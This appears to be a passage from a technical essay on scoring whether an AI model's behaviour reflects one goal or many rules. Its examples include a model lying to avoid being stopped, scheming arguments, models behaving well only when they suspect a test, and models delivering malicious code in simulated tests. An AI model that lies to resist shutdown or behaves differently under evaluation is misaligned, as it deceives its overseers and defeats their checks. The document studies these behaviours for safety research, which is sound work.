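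In the gridworld, the result for the straight run to the magenta balloon depends on the list of goals in the same way. Orseau and colleagues gave equal weight to four goals, so stating the goal took 1.39 of the agent description's 11.31 nats. The moves took the other 9.92 nats, if the three wrong goals contributed little. With 1,000 equally weighted goals, stating the goal would take 6.91 nats. If the added goals predicted the moves badly, the agent description's lead would fall from 6.85 nats (odds of 940 to 1) to about 1.3 nats (less than 4 to 1). The lead would disappear with about 3,800 goals, or about 390,000 for the detour to the blue balloon. Adding goals that predict nearly the same moves, such as "reach the cell next to the magenta balloon", would reduce the lead much less.

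Equal weight also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints uniformly on the circumference, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint uniformly along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint uniformly inside the circle.

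The same can happen with the list of 1,000 goals. Suppose they fall into ten families, and the family about keeping work going has five members. If the analyst gives equal weight to each family, and then to each member within a family, "keep the task from being stopped" has a prior probability of 1/50. Its description length falls from 10.0 to 5.6 bits, so the goal now beats the table by 2.4 bits instead of losing by 2.0.

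### Goals found by searching

Assigning 4 bits to a goal from a list of 16 is valid only if the analyst wrote the list before seeing the data. An analyst who reads the transcripts, tries out 40 goals and keeps the one that fits should add log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits, even if the write-up mentions only one goal. The real number of alternatives is probably larger than the analyst remembers, since people reject many ideas without writing them down. An unlimited search will always succeed, because some contrived goal fits each of the 256 possible patterns. "Have false reports on file for types 1, 3 and 6" is phrased as a goal, but stating it takes as many bits as stating the matching table.

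MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that does not penalize this search. They take a goal, find the softmax noise level at which it best predicts the behavior, and compare its predictions with random guessing. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and heads toward cheese 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 nats per decision, out of a possible 0.69.

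For the invented record, we can suppose that the model's goal concerns whether the task is stopped. The goal then scores 0.53 bits for each of the 80 runs in which a false report could affect that outcome, or 42.5 bits in total. The routine requests add nothing because the measure counts only outcomes that a system can influence. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score among all the candidates, regardless of their number or complexity. An analyst who searched 1,000 goals before finding this one would still report 42.5 bits. Subtracting about 10 bits to account for the search would leave about 32.5.

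One of their experiments shows the effect of leaving out a complexity penalty. An agent had to cross a grid to a target area while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four, the agent's score for its true goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares fitted its behavior better than the true one. A prior that penalized the extra detail would have offset some of that advantage.

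MacDermott and colleagues recognize that, without some restriction, any behavior maximizes some contrived goal. They therefore limit goals to chosen variables that exclude the system's own actions, and they mention a penalty on complex goals as an alternative. They accept that their measure would reveal little about a language model if the chosen variable were the text it writes. The measure also compares a goal only with chance, so a high score does not favor the goal hypothesis over the rule hypothesis.

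### Goals and triggers in the same vocabulary

An analyst who draws goals from a hand-written list and triggers from a vocabulary can unintentionally favor either the one-goal or the many-rules explanation. Building both from the same features is fairer. The goal can be encoded with the same code as the rule lists and the same vocabulary of 32 features, which includes "the task is about to be stopped". Stating that there is one goal takes 1.52 bits, stating that it involves one feature takes another 1.52, and naming the feature takes 5. Specifying whether the model tries to bring the situation about or prevent it takes one more bit. The goal therefore takes 9.0 bits, for a total description length of 88.1 bits.

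The single rule "if the task is about to be stopped, give a false report" took 8.0 bits, for a total of 87.1. This figure assumes that every rule has the same response, and it is 1.0 bit lower than the goal's total. If the rule also has to specify whether the response is a false report, a true report or a refusal, it needs another 1.6 bits, which brings its total to 88.7, or 0.6 bits higher than the goal's.

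| Explanation, with 32 features | Bits to state it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, response fixed in advance | 8.0 | 87.1 |
| One goal | 9.0 | 88.1 |
| One rule that states its response | 9.6 | 88.7 |
| Four rules, response fixed in advance | 30.6 | 109.7 |

This near-tie has the same cause as the one for the thermostat. The goal and the rule both use the concept of a task about to be stopped, and with that concept they predict the same reports. A larger vocabulary lengthens both descriptions by the same amount. The goal's 21.6-bit lead over the four-rule list is therefore mostly evidence for a general concept, which a single rule can also use.

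A record with more varied misconduct could distinguish the goal from the rule list. Suppose the model could misbehave in eight ways and used a different one in each of the four threatening situations, such as a false report to the operator and an altered log for the auditor. A rule list would need four triggers and four responses, or 42.6 bits in this code. The goal would still need only 9.0 bits, provided the planner correctly predicts which method would work in each situation. If the analyst instead learns from the transcripts which method the model used and then declares it the best one, the goal hypothesis needs 3 more bits for each method, or 12 more in total.

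### Who pays for the planner

A planner and a body of knowledge about the world could take far more bits to describe than any goal. Whether to add those bits to the goal hypothesis depends on what the rule hypothesis already includes. A language model that can complete a long programming job must be able to plan to some extent and must understand what a shutdown notice is. Both hypotheses have to account for these abilities, so their bits cancel. The description length of the goal hypothesis should include any further assumption it makes, such as that the model expected the operator to believe a false report. That assumption adds 1 bit if the analyst could equally well have assumed the opposite.

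Carlsmith discusses a similar division of complexity in his 2023 report on scheming. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had compared possible trained models by adding up the complexity of their world model, planning procedure and goal, and had treated the first two as the same for every model. Carlsmith agrees that the relevant complexity of a goal is what it adds once the model has a good picture of the world. He is less sure that planning is equally complex in all models, because in a "messy" system, reasoning about when to hide a goal might require its own machinery.

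Orseau and colleagues run into this problem when they consider a more general version of their method. Each device gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and each goal gets a weight in the same way. They also consider a "speed prior", which lowers the weight of programs that take a long time to run. This prior penalizes a device for all of its computation but doesn't penalize an agent for its planning. Since it may be possible to represent any device as an agent with a suitable goal, almost everything could then look like an agent.

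They suggest giving each goal a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). This doubles the number of bits counted for the goal, which squares its weight. A 4-bit goal drops from 1/16 to 1/256, and a 10-bit goal from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. In the invented record, doubling the number of bits for a goal from the list of 16 brings the total to 87.1 bits, the same as for the plain table.

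Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of two only as an example, and it is a rough substitute for the complexity of planning. It penalizes longer goals more, although the same planner could serve a long goal or a short one. A fixed penalty, added once, seems more natural. Each new scenario type that the goal predicts correctly could then offset up to one bit of that penalty relative to the plain table. A 50-bit penalty would decide the comparison in a test with eight scenario types but not in one with several hundred.

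### Short to state and likely to be learned

Even if a goal is short in the analyst's vocabulary, training may rarely produce it. A two-part code gives shorter descriptions a higher prior probability by definition, and Carlsmith warns against treating this as a discovery about simplicity. "The murderer is a man" has a higher prior probability than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but this "trivial simplicity" has nothing to do with how training works.

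Carlsmith distinguishes it from two more substantial kinds of simplicity. The first is measured by the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Changing the language shifts program lengths by up to a constant. Theorists often ignore this constant, but Carlsmith is not sure that it is harmless here. In the invented record, 2 bits were enough to change the verdict. The second is measured by the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this measure because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

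Networks seem inherently biased toward simple functions. Many parameter settings can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that a function's probability under random settings falls roughly exponentially as its description gets longer, much as 2^(−ℓ) does. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the volume of the parameter region around a trained network in which behavior stays similar. The negative logarithm of that volume measures how much information the network contains, and it grew as language models trained.

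One could base a goal's prior on the total volume of parameter space occupied by networks that pursue it. This prior would come from training instead of from an analyst's choice of words. But Scherlis and Belrose measure the neighborhood of a single network, and the networks that share a goal might be scattered over many such neighborhoods. A preference for simple functions also doesn't settle whether a network can implement one goal plus a planner more simply than a handful of rules.

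### Arguments about simple goals and numerous goals

The fullest debate about which goals training favors concerns scheming, which here means behaving well during training in order to gain power later. According to the simplicity argument, almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, so training could produce one with a very simple goal. A model that pursues exactly what its developers specified needs a particular goal, which may be complicated. The argument's conclusion is that if training favors simple models, it should favor schemers.

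Carlsmith thinks the advantage of a simpler goal is probably tiny. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is, so adopting one of them as a goal may require little more than a pointer to it. If a model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them, so choosing the simplest concept instead of an average one saves at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

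The same 50 bits would outweigh the fixed goal pattern's lead over the plain table by a factor of more than six. Bits in an observer's description and parameters in a network are on different scales, and saving one parameter doesn't necessarily double a goal's probability. Carlsmith also points out an odd implication of the simplicity argument. If training selected mostly for simplicity, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, just because that goal was the simplest.

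The counting argument instead concludes that training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals could motivate a schemer than could make an honest model earn high reward. Carlsmith calls this the strict version and doubts the step from "more numerous" to "more probable". If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat at a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Training could also easily overcome even an enormous imbalance. If there were 2^100 scheming goals for each alternative (an invented figure), and each training step could at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred extra steps would be enough. A large training run may have more than a million steps.

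Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability without a strong reason to expect otherwise. For the invented record, the argument would be that a large share of plausible goals would lead a model to resist being stopped.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that a parallel argument leads to a false conclusion. One experiment trained a network on 992 addition problems out of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. A function that gives an arbitrary answer to every pair takes about 1.43 billion bits to specify, and the 992 examples determine only about 14,200 of them. Nearly all the functions that fit the examples therefore fail on new problems. If training chose among these functions with equal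 probability, networks would almost never generalize, but in practice they do, and wider networks usually generalize better. Belrose and Pope conclude that equal weighting is unsound for goals too, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

They also question whether a model has an underlying goal to count. In their view, it learns many heuristics that activate in particular contexts, and observers may then summarize the resulting behavior as a goal. This is close to the rule hypothesis, except that they treat the goal as another description of the same behavior.

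Some commenters on the essay argue that Belrose and Pope should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Consider all programs of 20 bits. If 8 bits are enough to specify one function, the other 12 can take any values, so 4,096 programs produce it. A function that needs 15 bits has only 32 programs. The function with the shorter description is therefore 128 times as probable, which matches a prior of 2^(−ℓ). With this method, the counting argument correctly predicts that networks generalize, and the counting and simplicity arguments become two versions of the same argument.

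This reply answers the objection to counting as a method, but it doesn't show that scheming is likely. Another commenter asks why the number of goals matters if goals are weighted by simplicity, since the simplest goal that fits should then be favored. The defenders respond that "pick any goal at random" is itself a short specification, and that a sufficiently capable model could do well in training with almost any goal. Evidence about addition problems doesn't settle this, because a schemer need not be overfitted. It can pursue the same goal during and after training, and behave differently only because its opportunities have changed.

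*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that the discussion should focus on the selection process. Most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would presumably not give it legs, but evolution regularly produces legs because they are useful. Counting possible goals could be just as misleading about what training produces.

### Priors implied by training

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from that selection process, in which reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns inside a model lead to rewarded behavior. They identify three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest possible reward: seeking reward or something closely tied to it, scheming for a later goal, and a "kludge" of several motives, some of them active only in certain contexts. The more a kludge's motives depend on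 context, the closer it comes to the rule hypothesis.

All three can do equally well in training, so training performance cannot distinguish them. The outcome then depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning every influence other than selection on behavior.

| Implicit prior | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Behavior close to that of the model before reinforcement learning |
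| Simplicity | Reward-seeking and scheming, because one general motive may need fewer parameters |
| Counting | Scheming over reward-seeking |
| Speed | Context-bound motives over both general ones, and reward-seeking over scheming |
| Loss of unused tendencies | Reward-seeking, if training never exercises a schemer's other aims |
| Salience | The motives that the developers intended and described |

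Simplicity and speed favor opposite sides of the choice between one goal and many rules. The variety of training also matters, because a patchwork of narrow motives does badly in an unfamiliar training environment, so every new environment should strengthen more general motives. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each could be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference and advise predicting from the posterior instead of picking the motivation that selection favors most. They don't quantify the implicit priors, so an analyst who wants to use them has to supply the numbers.

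Most of these considerations affect the prior odds between the goal and rule hypotheses as wholes. The bits needed to specify a particular goal should not change those odds, because the goal hypothesis's marginal likelihood already accounts for them. An analyst who adds 10 bits for choosing one goal out of 1,000, and then also lowers the prior odds of the goal hypothesis because there are so many possible goals, counts the same uncertainty twice.

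### Reporting where the verdict flips

No method of assigning prior probabilities to goals is clearly right, so reporting only a posterior probability would hide the most disputable part of the calculation. An analyst can instead report the Bayes factor and its inverse, which is the prior odds at which the two hypotheses end up equally probable. For example, if the Bayes factor favors the goal hypothesis by 16 to 1, the rule hypothesis remains more probable only for someone who considered it more than 16 times as probable beforehand.

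| Goal hypothesis | Rule hypothesis | Goal's lead in bits | Prior odds at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal from a list of 16 | Plain table | 4.0 | 16 to 1 for rules |
| One goal from a list of 1,000 | Plain table | −2.0 | 4 to 1 for a goal |
| One goal from 32 features | One trigger, same features | −1.0 | 2 to 1 for a goal |
| One goal from 32 features | Four triggers, same features | 21.6 | 3 million to 1 for rules |

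Readers can then apply their own priors. Someone who thinks training makes rules ten times as probable as a goal would still slightly favor the goal in the first row, at 1.6 to 1, but would favor the rules in the second and third. Hardly anyone's prior would change the conclusion in the last row, though that row compares the goal only with a list that names each threat separately.

The goal would lose its lead over the plain table if specifying it took 8 bits, and it helps to report this threshold too. Researchers can use the same calculation to decide how many scenario types they need. A goal chosen from a list of 1,000 can beat the table only if there are more than 10 types, and a goal chosen from a list of a million needs more than 20.

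More scenario types of the same sort would not break the near-tie in the third row, because the goal and the single trigger would keep making the same predictions. A more useful test would be a scenario where a false report gets the task stopped sooner, perhaps because the operator is checking the logs and has told the model so. The single trigger still predicts a false report, while the goal predicts a true one if the model believes the operator. With a 10% error rate, one such run shifts the odds by a factor of 9, more than enough to overcome the single trigger's 2-to-1 advantage.

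## Scoring mixtures of goals and rules

A Bayes factor compares only the hypotheses that the analyst enters, and a single goal without exceptions and a list of unconnected rules are two extremes. Suppose the invented record changes only in scenario type 3, where an auditor is about to suspend the work, and the model now reports truthfully in 18 of 20 of those runs. The hypothesis that the model's goal is to "keep the task from being stopped" predicts this behavior wrongly. Stating the goal takes 9.0 bits and encoding the data takes 119.2, for a total of 128.2 bits. Three separate rules, one for each remaining threat, take a total of 102.4 bits with the same vocabulary of 32 features. This is 25.8 bits shorter, which corresponds to odds of nearly 60 million to 1 in favor of the rules.

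Adding a third hypothesis reverses this result. "The model tries to keep the task from being stopped, except when an auditor is about to suspend it" takes 97.2 bits, 5.2 fewer than the three rules. An analyst who left it out of the comparison would have reported overwhelming evidence against a goal.

### What an exception has to earn

An exception is a rule attached to a goal. Its trigger takes as many bits as any other trigger, and it saves bits only in runs where the behavior differs from what the goal predicts.

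Here the trigger takes 6.5 bits. Encoding the number of exceptions takes 1.5 bits for none and 2.5 bits for one. With only two possible answers, the exception reverses the goal's prediction, so the response needs no bits of its own. Adding the exception shortens the encoded data from 119.2 to 79.1 bits. The saving would be 50.7 bits if the error rate were fixed at 10%. It is smaller because, without the exception, the auditor runs count as errors and the fitted error rate rises to 20%, so those runs take fewer bits to encode than they would at 10%.

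| Explanation of the changed record | Bits to state it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, with exceptions allowed but none used | 10.6 | 129.7 |
| Three separate rules | 23.3 | 102.4 |
| Goal with one exception | 18.1 | 97.2 |
| Two ordered rules | 17.6 | 96.7 |
| Plain table | 8.0 | 87.1 |

The two ordered rules are "if an auditor is about to suspend the work, report truthfully" and "otherwise, if the task is about to be stopped, give a false report". They score nearly the same as the goal because both explanations use the concept of a task about to be stopped. The plain table scores best because it has only eight entries, and an odd entry adds no more to the description length than a regular one. A goal with one exception scores better than the table only when there are at least 19 scenario types.

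An exception that never contradicts the goal lengthens the description without improving its predictions. "Tell the truth when a client wants a delivery date" would add 7.5 bits and save none, because the default already predicts truthful reports there. For the same reason, we cannot tell from the record whether the trigger is "an auditor is about to suspend the work" or the broader "an auditor is present". They differ only for the auditor's routine request, where the model reports truthfully under either trigger.

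With enough exceptions, a goal takes more bits to describe than separate rules. If the model lied in only two of the four threatening situations, the goal and its two exceptions would take 25.8 bits, while two separate rules would take 15.6. With 20 threatening situations, the goal could have up to nine exceptions and still take fewer bits than separate rules for the situations in which the model lied (up to eight if the code corrects for the order of the rules).

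Some goals are active only in certain settings, like those in Mallen and Shlegeris's "kludge" of motives. An analyst can describe such a goal by naming those settings instead of listing exceptions. Suppose the model lies about threats in coding jobs but never in customer-support chats. The goal limited to coding jobs again takes 18.1 bits. Four rules take 54.6 bits if each trigger repeats the setting, but 42.9 if they are in an ordered list that begins with "in a support chat, report truthfully". An analyst who repeats the setting in every rule therefore overstates the goal's advantage by almost 12 bits.

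### Behaving well only when tested

Safety researchers worry in particular that a model might pursue its goal except when it thinks it is being tested. The harmless alternative is that the model has no such goal and reports truthfully, with occasional errors. If the model recognizes every test, both hypotheses predict the same behavior in every test run. The Bayes factor is then 1, and more clean runs would not change it.

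The harmless hypothesis still has the shorter description, because it needs neither the goal nor the exception. The difference of 18.1 bits, or odds of about 280,000 to 1, comes entirely from the choice of code and existed before the first test. An analyst who reports it as a test result is presenting a prior as evidence.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the general result that no procedure using only behavior from a test regime can distinguish two hypotheses about a model that imply the same behavior throughout that regime, even if they imply very different behavior elsewhere. In a simulated gridworld that illustrates this, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava, and the bridge always has visible guardrails during tests. A robust agent avoids lava everywhere, while a conditional agent takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails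 and a risky shortcut otherwise. In 100,000 test episodes each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. Outside the tests, where guardrails were present only half the time, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.381%.

Given those rates, nine failures in 100,000 test episodes favor the robust agent by a Bayes factor of only 1.06. A single failure outside the tests favors the conditional agent by a factor of about 2,000.

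Real models may recognize some tests and miss others, in which case the Bayes factor changes a little. Suppose a model with the hidden goal lies in 90% of the runs it believes are real and 10% of those it recognizes as tests, while a harmless model lies in 10% of all runs. If the model with the hidden goal recognizes 95% of tests, it lies in 14% of them. If the model being tested is in fact harmless, each run favors the harmless hypothesis by only 0.01 bits on average. A run that a model with the hidden goal was certain to believe was real would favor it by 2.5 bits, about 240 times as much. Making tests harder to recognize can therefore be far more useful than running more of them.

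There is also a limit on how much a model can change its behavior between tests and real use, because it can respond only to differences it can observe. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

V ≤ √(2 × I)

where V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any behavior, and I is the information, in nats, that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. If those observations amount to a hint that is right 55% of the time, I is 0.005 and the difference is at most about 10 percentage points. A reliable hint makes the bound useless.

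The exception's trigger may be narrower than "I am being tested". Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to output one label when the system prompt signaled an evaluation and another when it signaled deployment. With the original wording, the model chose correctly on every new request. With paraphrased signals, it gave the right label in 459 of 2,880 cases, and the deployment label appeared only once. The model had learned to respond to particular phrases, which suggests trying several wordings of the same test. A more capable model could still pick up on many other cues.

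This difficulty has already affected the interpretation of real results. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models simulated cybersecurity challenges based on 100 scenarios and checked whether they tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the later Claude models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of alignment, and the researchers conclude that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Both "better aligned" and "behaves well when it suspects a test" predict almost no attacks, so the low attack rates are only weak evidence for one over the other.

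Scoring the second hypothesis requires an estimate of how often the model suspected a test, and that estimate depends on how researchers measure suspicion. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its written reasoning in 2% of runs, but when asked afterward what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may not write down everything it suspects. With the lying rates from the example above, the predicted rate of misconduct is 88% using the first figure and 54% using the second.

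Anthropic has also used internal activations to measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these measurements linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the belief changed behavior. Calculating a Bayes factor requires that estimate, including whether the model behaved better or worse.

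The opposite exception is also possible, where a model is harmless except when it thinks nothing around it is real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the runs, and it called the tool results fabricated in its reasoning in 89%. Those attacks went beyond its instructions even in a simulation, but they are weaker evidence about what it would do to real people.

### Goals that change

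A goal can also change partway through a task. Orseau and colleagues steered their triangle toward the magenta balloon and then, before it got there, toward the green one. They scored the run in three ways.

| Description of the run | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.1 |
| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent that may switch goals | 30.3 |

When the only options are the device and the fixed-goal agent, the odds favor the device by about a trillion to 1. No single balloon explains the route, so a fixed-goal agent has to treat much of it as error. If the agent can switch goals, the odds favor the agent over the device by 34.2 nats, or roughly 700 trillion to 1.

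The switching version uses a prior in which the probability of changing goals at step t is 1/(t + 1), so the probability of keeping the current goal is t/(t + 1). Over t steps without a switch, the probabilities of keeping the goal multiply to 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1). Allowing switches that never happen therefore adds at most ln(t + 1) nats to the description length, which is 3.3 nats for 25 steps and 6.9 nats for 1,000. This is the same kind of penalty as the 1.5 bits for stating that a goal has no exceptions.

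A switch at step t adds about ln(t + 1) nats to the description length for its timing, plus ln 4 for the choice among four goals. At step 20, that is 4.4 nats, far less than the almost 62 nats the fixed-goal agent lost by being unable to switch.

If switching goals carried no penalty, though, a goal hypothesis could fit any behavior. An analyst could explain each of the triangle's moves by naming whichever balloon lay in that direction. Naming one of four goals at every step takes ln 4, or 1.39 nats per step, the same as guessing blindly among the four moves, so the goals would predict nothing. To offset the 4.4 nats added by a switch, a new goal has to last at least four steps if it picks out a single best move each time, and seven if two moves are always equally good. Orseau and colleagues therefore regard a system that switches goals as an agent only if it switches rarely.

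The comparison allowed the agent to switch during the run but required the device to keep one table of contexts and moves throughout, even though a reactive system could also change its habits halfway. A fairer comparison would allow both to switch, with the same penalty for switching. Given its 34-nat lead, the agent could easily still win, but no one has calculated the margin.

For language models, the equivalent of switching at every step is assigning a new goal to every scenario type. For example, the model might want to stay in operation when it talks to the operator, to impress the manager when it talks to the manager, and to avoid blame when it talks to the auditor. Each goal may sound plausible in its own transcript, but describing them all takes about as many bits as describing separate rules.

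### Programs that combine rules and planning

Programs can express all of these mixtures in one language, since a program can contain fixed responses, a search for the best route to a target, and conditions for choosing between them. In ROTE, a system by Jha and colleagues, a language model writes candidate programs to explain observed actions. ROTE then combines the predictions of up to 30 candidates, weighted by Bayes' rule.

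Each program's prior is the probability the language model gives to its text, which is the product of its token probabilities. Longer programs tend to get lower priors because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, and the model is also instructed to write concise code. ROTE has no separate penalty for length. It uses the fixed error model, so with six possible actions and an error rate of 10%, each of the five wrong actions would get a probability of 2%.

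This prior suits forecasting but is awkward for a Bayes factor. The language model computes it after reading the observed actions, and the likelihood then scores the program on the same actions, so the data count twice. A program that just copied the record could score well on both the prior and the likelihood. To compare goals with rules, an analyst should generate the programs from one part of the record and score them on another.

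Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two environments. In a gridworld called Construction, agents move among walls and colored blocks, following one of ten hand-written scripts, and ten people also acted out the scripts. In Partnr, a household simulator, language-model agents choose among 19 tools to do chores. The rivals were a neural network trained to imitate recorded behavior, a language model asked directly for the next action, and the goal-based *AutoToM*. ROTE beat all three. For the methods that use a language model, the best accuracies were:

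| Predicted behavior | ROTE | Direct prompting | *AutoToM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| Human players, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household agents, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Random guessing would score about 17% in the gridworld and 5% in the household, so *AutoToM* was close to chance in two of the three rows. With two of the three language models it scored zero throughout, which looks more like a failure to produce usable answers than a wrong theory of the agents. Beating it is therefore weak evidence of how well a working goal-based method would have done.

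In another test, ROTE observed a scripted agent for 20 steps and then predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different grid, without writing new programs or reweighting the existing ones. Its accuracy fell but stayed above that of every other method tested. A description that captured only the first grid's layout would not have transferred.

ROTE was not statistically significantly worse than 25 human predictors at forecasting the scripted agents, and it matched people at forecasting other people's next moves. The human predictors had first watched three extra runs by the same agent, which ROTE was not given. With so few people, however, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

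These results don't show that the observed behavior lacked goals. Three of the ten scripts planned their routes with A* search, a standard path-finding method, and the household agents were following instructions such as cleaning up all the toys in a bedroom. A program that predicts such agents may contain the goal, or it may use a few rules that imitate the behavior well enough over 20 steps.

To compare the two explanations, an analyst could group the candidate programs by whether they search for ways to reach a target, then add up the posterior weights in each group. Programs that combine this kind of search with fixed rules will need their own group. For example, one of the A* scripts tours the corners of the grid and plans its route to avoid colored blocks, but if it ever picks up a colored block, it drops the block immediately, regardless of its plan.

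## Applying the scores to language-model test records

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) altered one detail of a situation after another and recorded how a language model's behavior changed. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to make a company's email to investors as compelling as possible. One of the company's files showed that its largest client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product for surveillance of ethnic minorities. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. In most of the others, it improved the email and left the surveillance out. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the model raised no concerns.

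This kind of disclosure is arguably good behavior, but it raises the same question as a false report, because it could come from one ethical goal or from several separate triggers. Ideally, an analyst would write down the hypotheses and their predicted rates before seeing any results. The rates for Kimi K2.5 are already public, so the scores below can only illustrate the method.

### Who receives the email

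The researchers kept the surveillance material the same and changed only the recipient.

| Recipient | Disclosure rate | Has money at stake | Could act against the surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| New investors | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| Company's acquirer | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| Reporter | 29% | No | Yes |
| License regulator | 23% | No | Yes |
| Internal newsletter | 16% | No | No |
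| Landlords | 11% | No | No |

Singh and colleagues proposed the distinction in the third column. The entries in the fourth are an assumption for this example.

A model with one ethical goal might disclose at the same rate whoever receives the email. Singh and colleagues expected a purely ethical model to behave more like this. If the model also plans, it should disclose more often to people who could do something about the surveillance. A model trying to protect recipients from a bad decision should disclose more often to those with money at stake. The rule hypothesis gives each recipient a separate rate. None of these hypotheses specifies exact rates, so each unknown rate gets a uniform prior.

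The published rates don't include run counts for each recipient. Singh and colleagues asked a follow-up question in 70 runs where the model had disclosed to investors. At a disclosure rate of 65%, that suggests about 108 runs with investors. The scores below use two assumed counts, 25 and 100 runs per recipient, with the number of disclosures rounded to a whole number.

| Explanation | Bits, 25 runs each (assumed) | Bits, 100 runs each (assumed) |
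|---|---|---|
| Ethical goal, one rate for everyone | 174.4 | 688.5 |
| Ethical goal, higher rate for those who could act | 160.3 | 621.7 |
| Protective goal, higher rate for those with money at stake | 145.1 | 560.6 |
| Separate rate for each recipient | 148.2 | 546.6 |

Even with 25 runs each, the uniform ethical goal takes 26.2 bits more than the separate rates, which puts the odds against it at almost 80 million to 1. It does only slightly better than coin tossing, which takes 175 bits. Adding a planner shortens the description by 14 bits, but it is still 12 bits longer than the one using separate rates, mainly because the model so rarely told the reporter or the regulator.

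The protective goal scores much better, but whether it beats the separate rates depends on the missing run counts. With 25 runs each, it leads by 3.1 bits. With 100 runs each, it trails by 14.0 bits, or odds of about 16,000 to 1 against it, because a single rate for everyone with money at stake cannot fit both 88% for the board and 56% for the acquirer.

The protective goal's score also leaves out the bits for choosing the two groups. There are 63 ways to divide seven recipients into two groups, and Singh and colleagues described the financial pattern after seeing the rates. Counting about 6 bits for that choice turns the 3.1-bit lead into a 2.9-bit deficit. A single rule, "if the recipient has money at stake, disclose", would also fit as well as the protective goal. The recipient data are therefore strong evidence against a uniform ethical goal, but they give little reason to prefer a protective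 goal to a rule with the same trigger.

### Removing one concern at a time

Singh and colleagues also changed the prompt and the company's files to remove possible reasons for disclosing.

| Change | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Prompt warns that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| File states that the operations are legal | 56% |
| File states that investors face no risk | 54% |
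| Prompt no longer mentions an automated workflow | 51% |
| File describes surveillance of vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Several concerns removed together | about 3% |
| Mundane file | 0% |

Removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of removing any other single concern, which fits an ethical goal. But the model still disclosed in 35% of runs without that content. Whether this counts against the ethical-goal explanation depends on how much disclosure the analyst expected to remain, and Singh and colleagues did not give a predicted rate.

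If the analyst predicts 5%, treating any remaining disclosures as errors, and we assume 100 runs, the 35 disclosures would take 59.6 more bits to encode than with a free rate. A prediction of 20% would need only 5.7 more bits, which reduces the odds against the goal to about 50 to 1. The higher figure is defensible because the change had not removed every ethical concern. When the researchers required the model to justify its edits, it still gave ethical reasons in 26% of the vehicle-surveillance runs, down from 84%.

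The company's country had a more puzzling effect. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosure from 65% to 59% in the original version, and from 18% to 13% after the researchers removed several other concerns. When they also removed a remark that investor materials described the client only vaguely, the move lowered disclosure from 19% to 3%. They concluded that stronger motives had masked the country's influence.

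Separate triggers could produce masking without any special interaction. Suppose each trigger fires independently and any one is enough to cause disclosure. A country trigger that fires in 12% of runs would then matter only when no other trigger fired, so it would raise disclosure from 59% to 64%, from 13% to 23%, and from 3% to 15%. If a single goal instead added up all the concerns and acted through a softmax, a country weight large enough to raise disclosure from 13% to 21% would raise it from 3% to only 5%.

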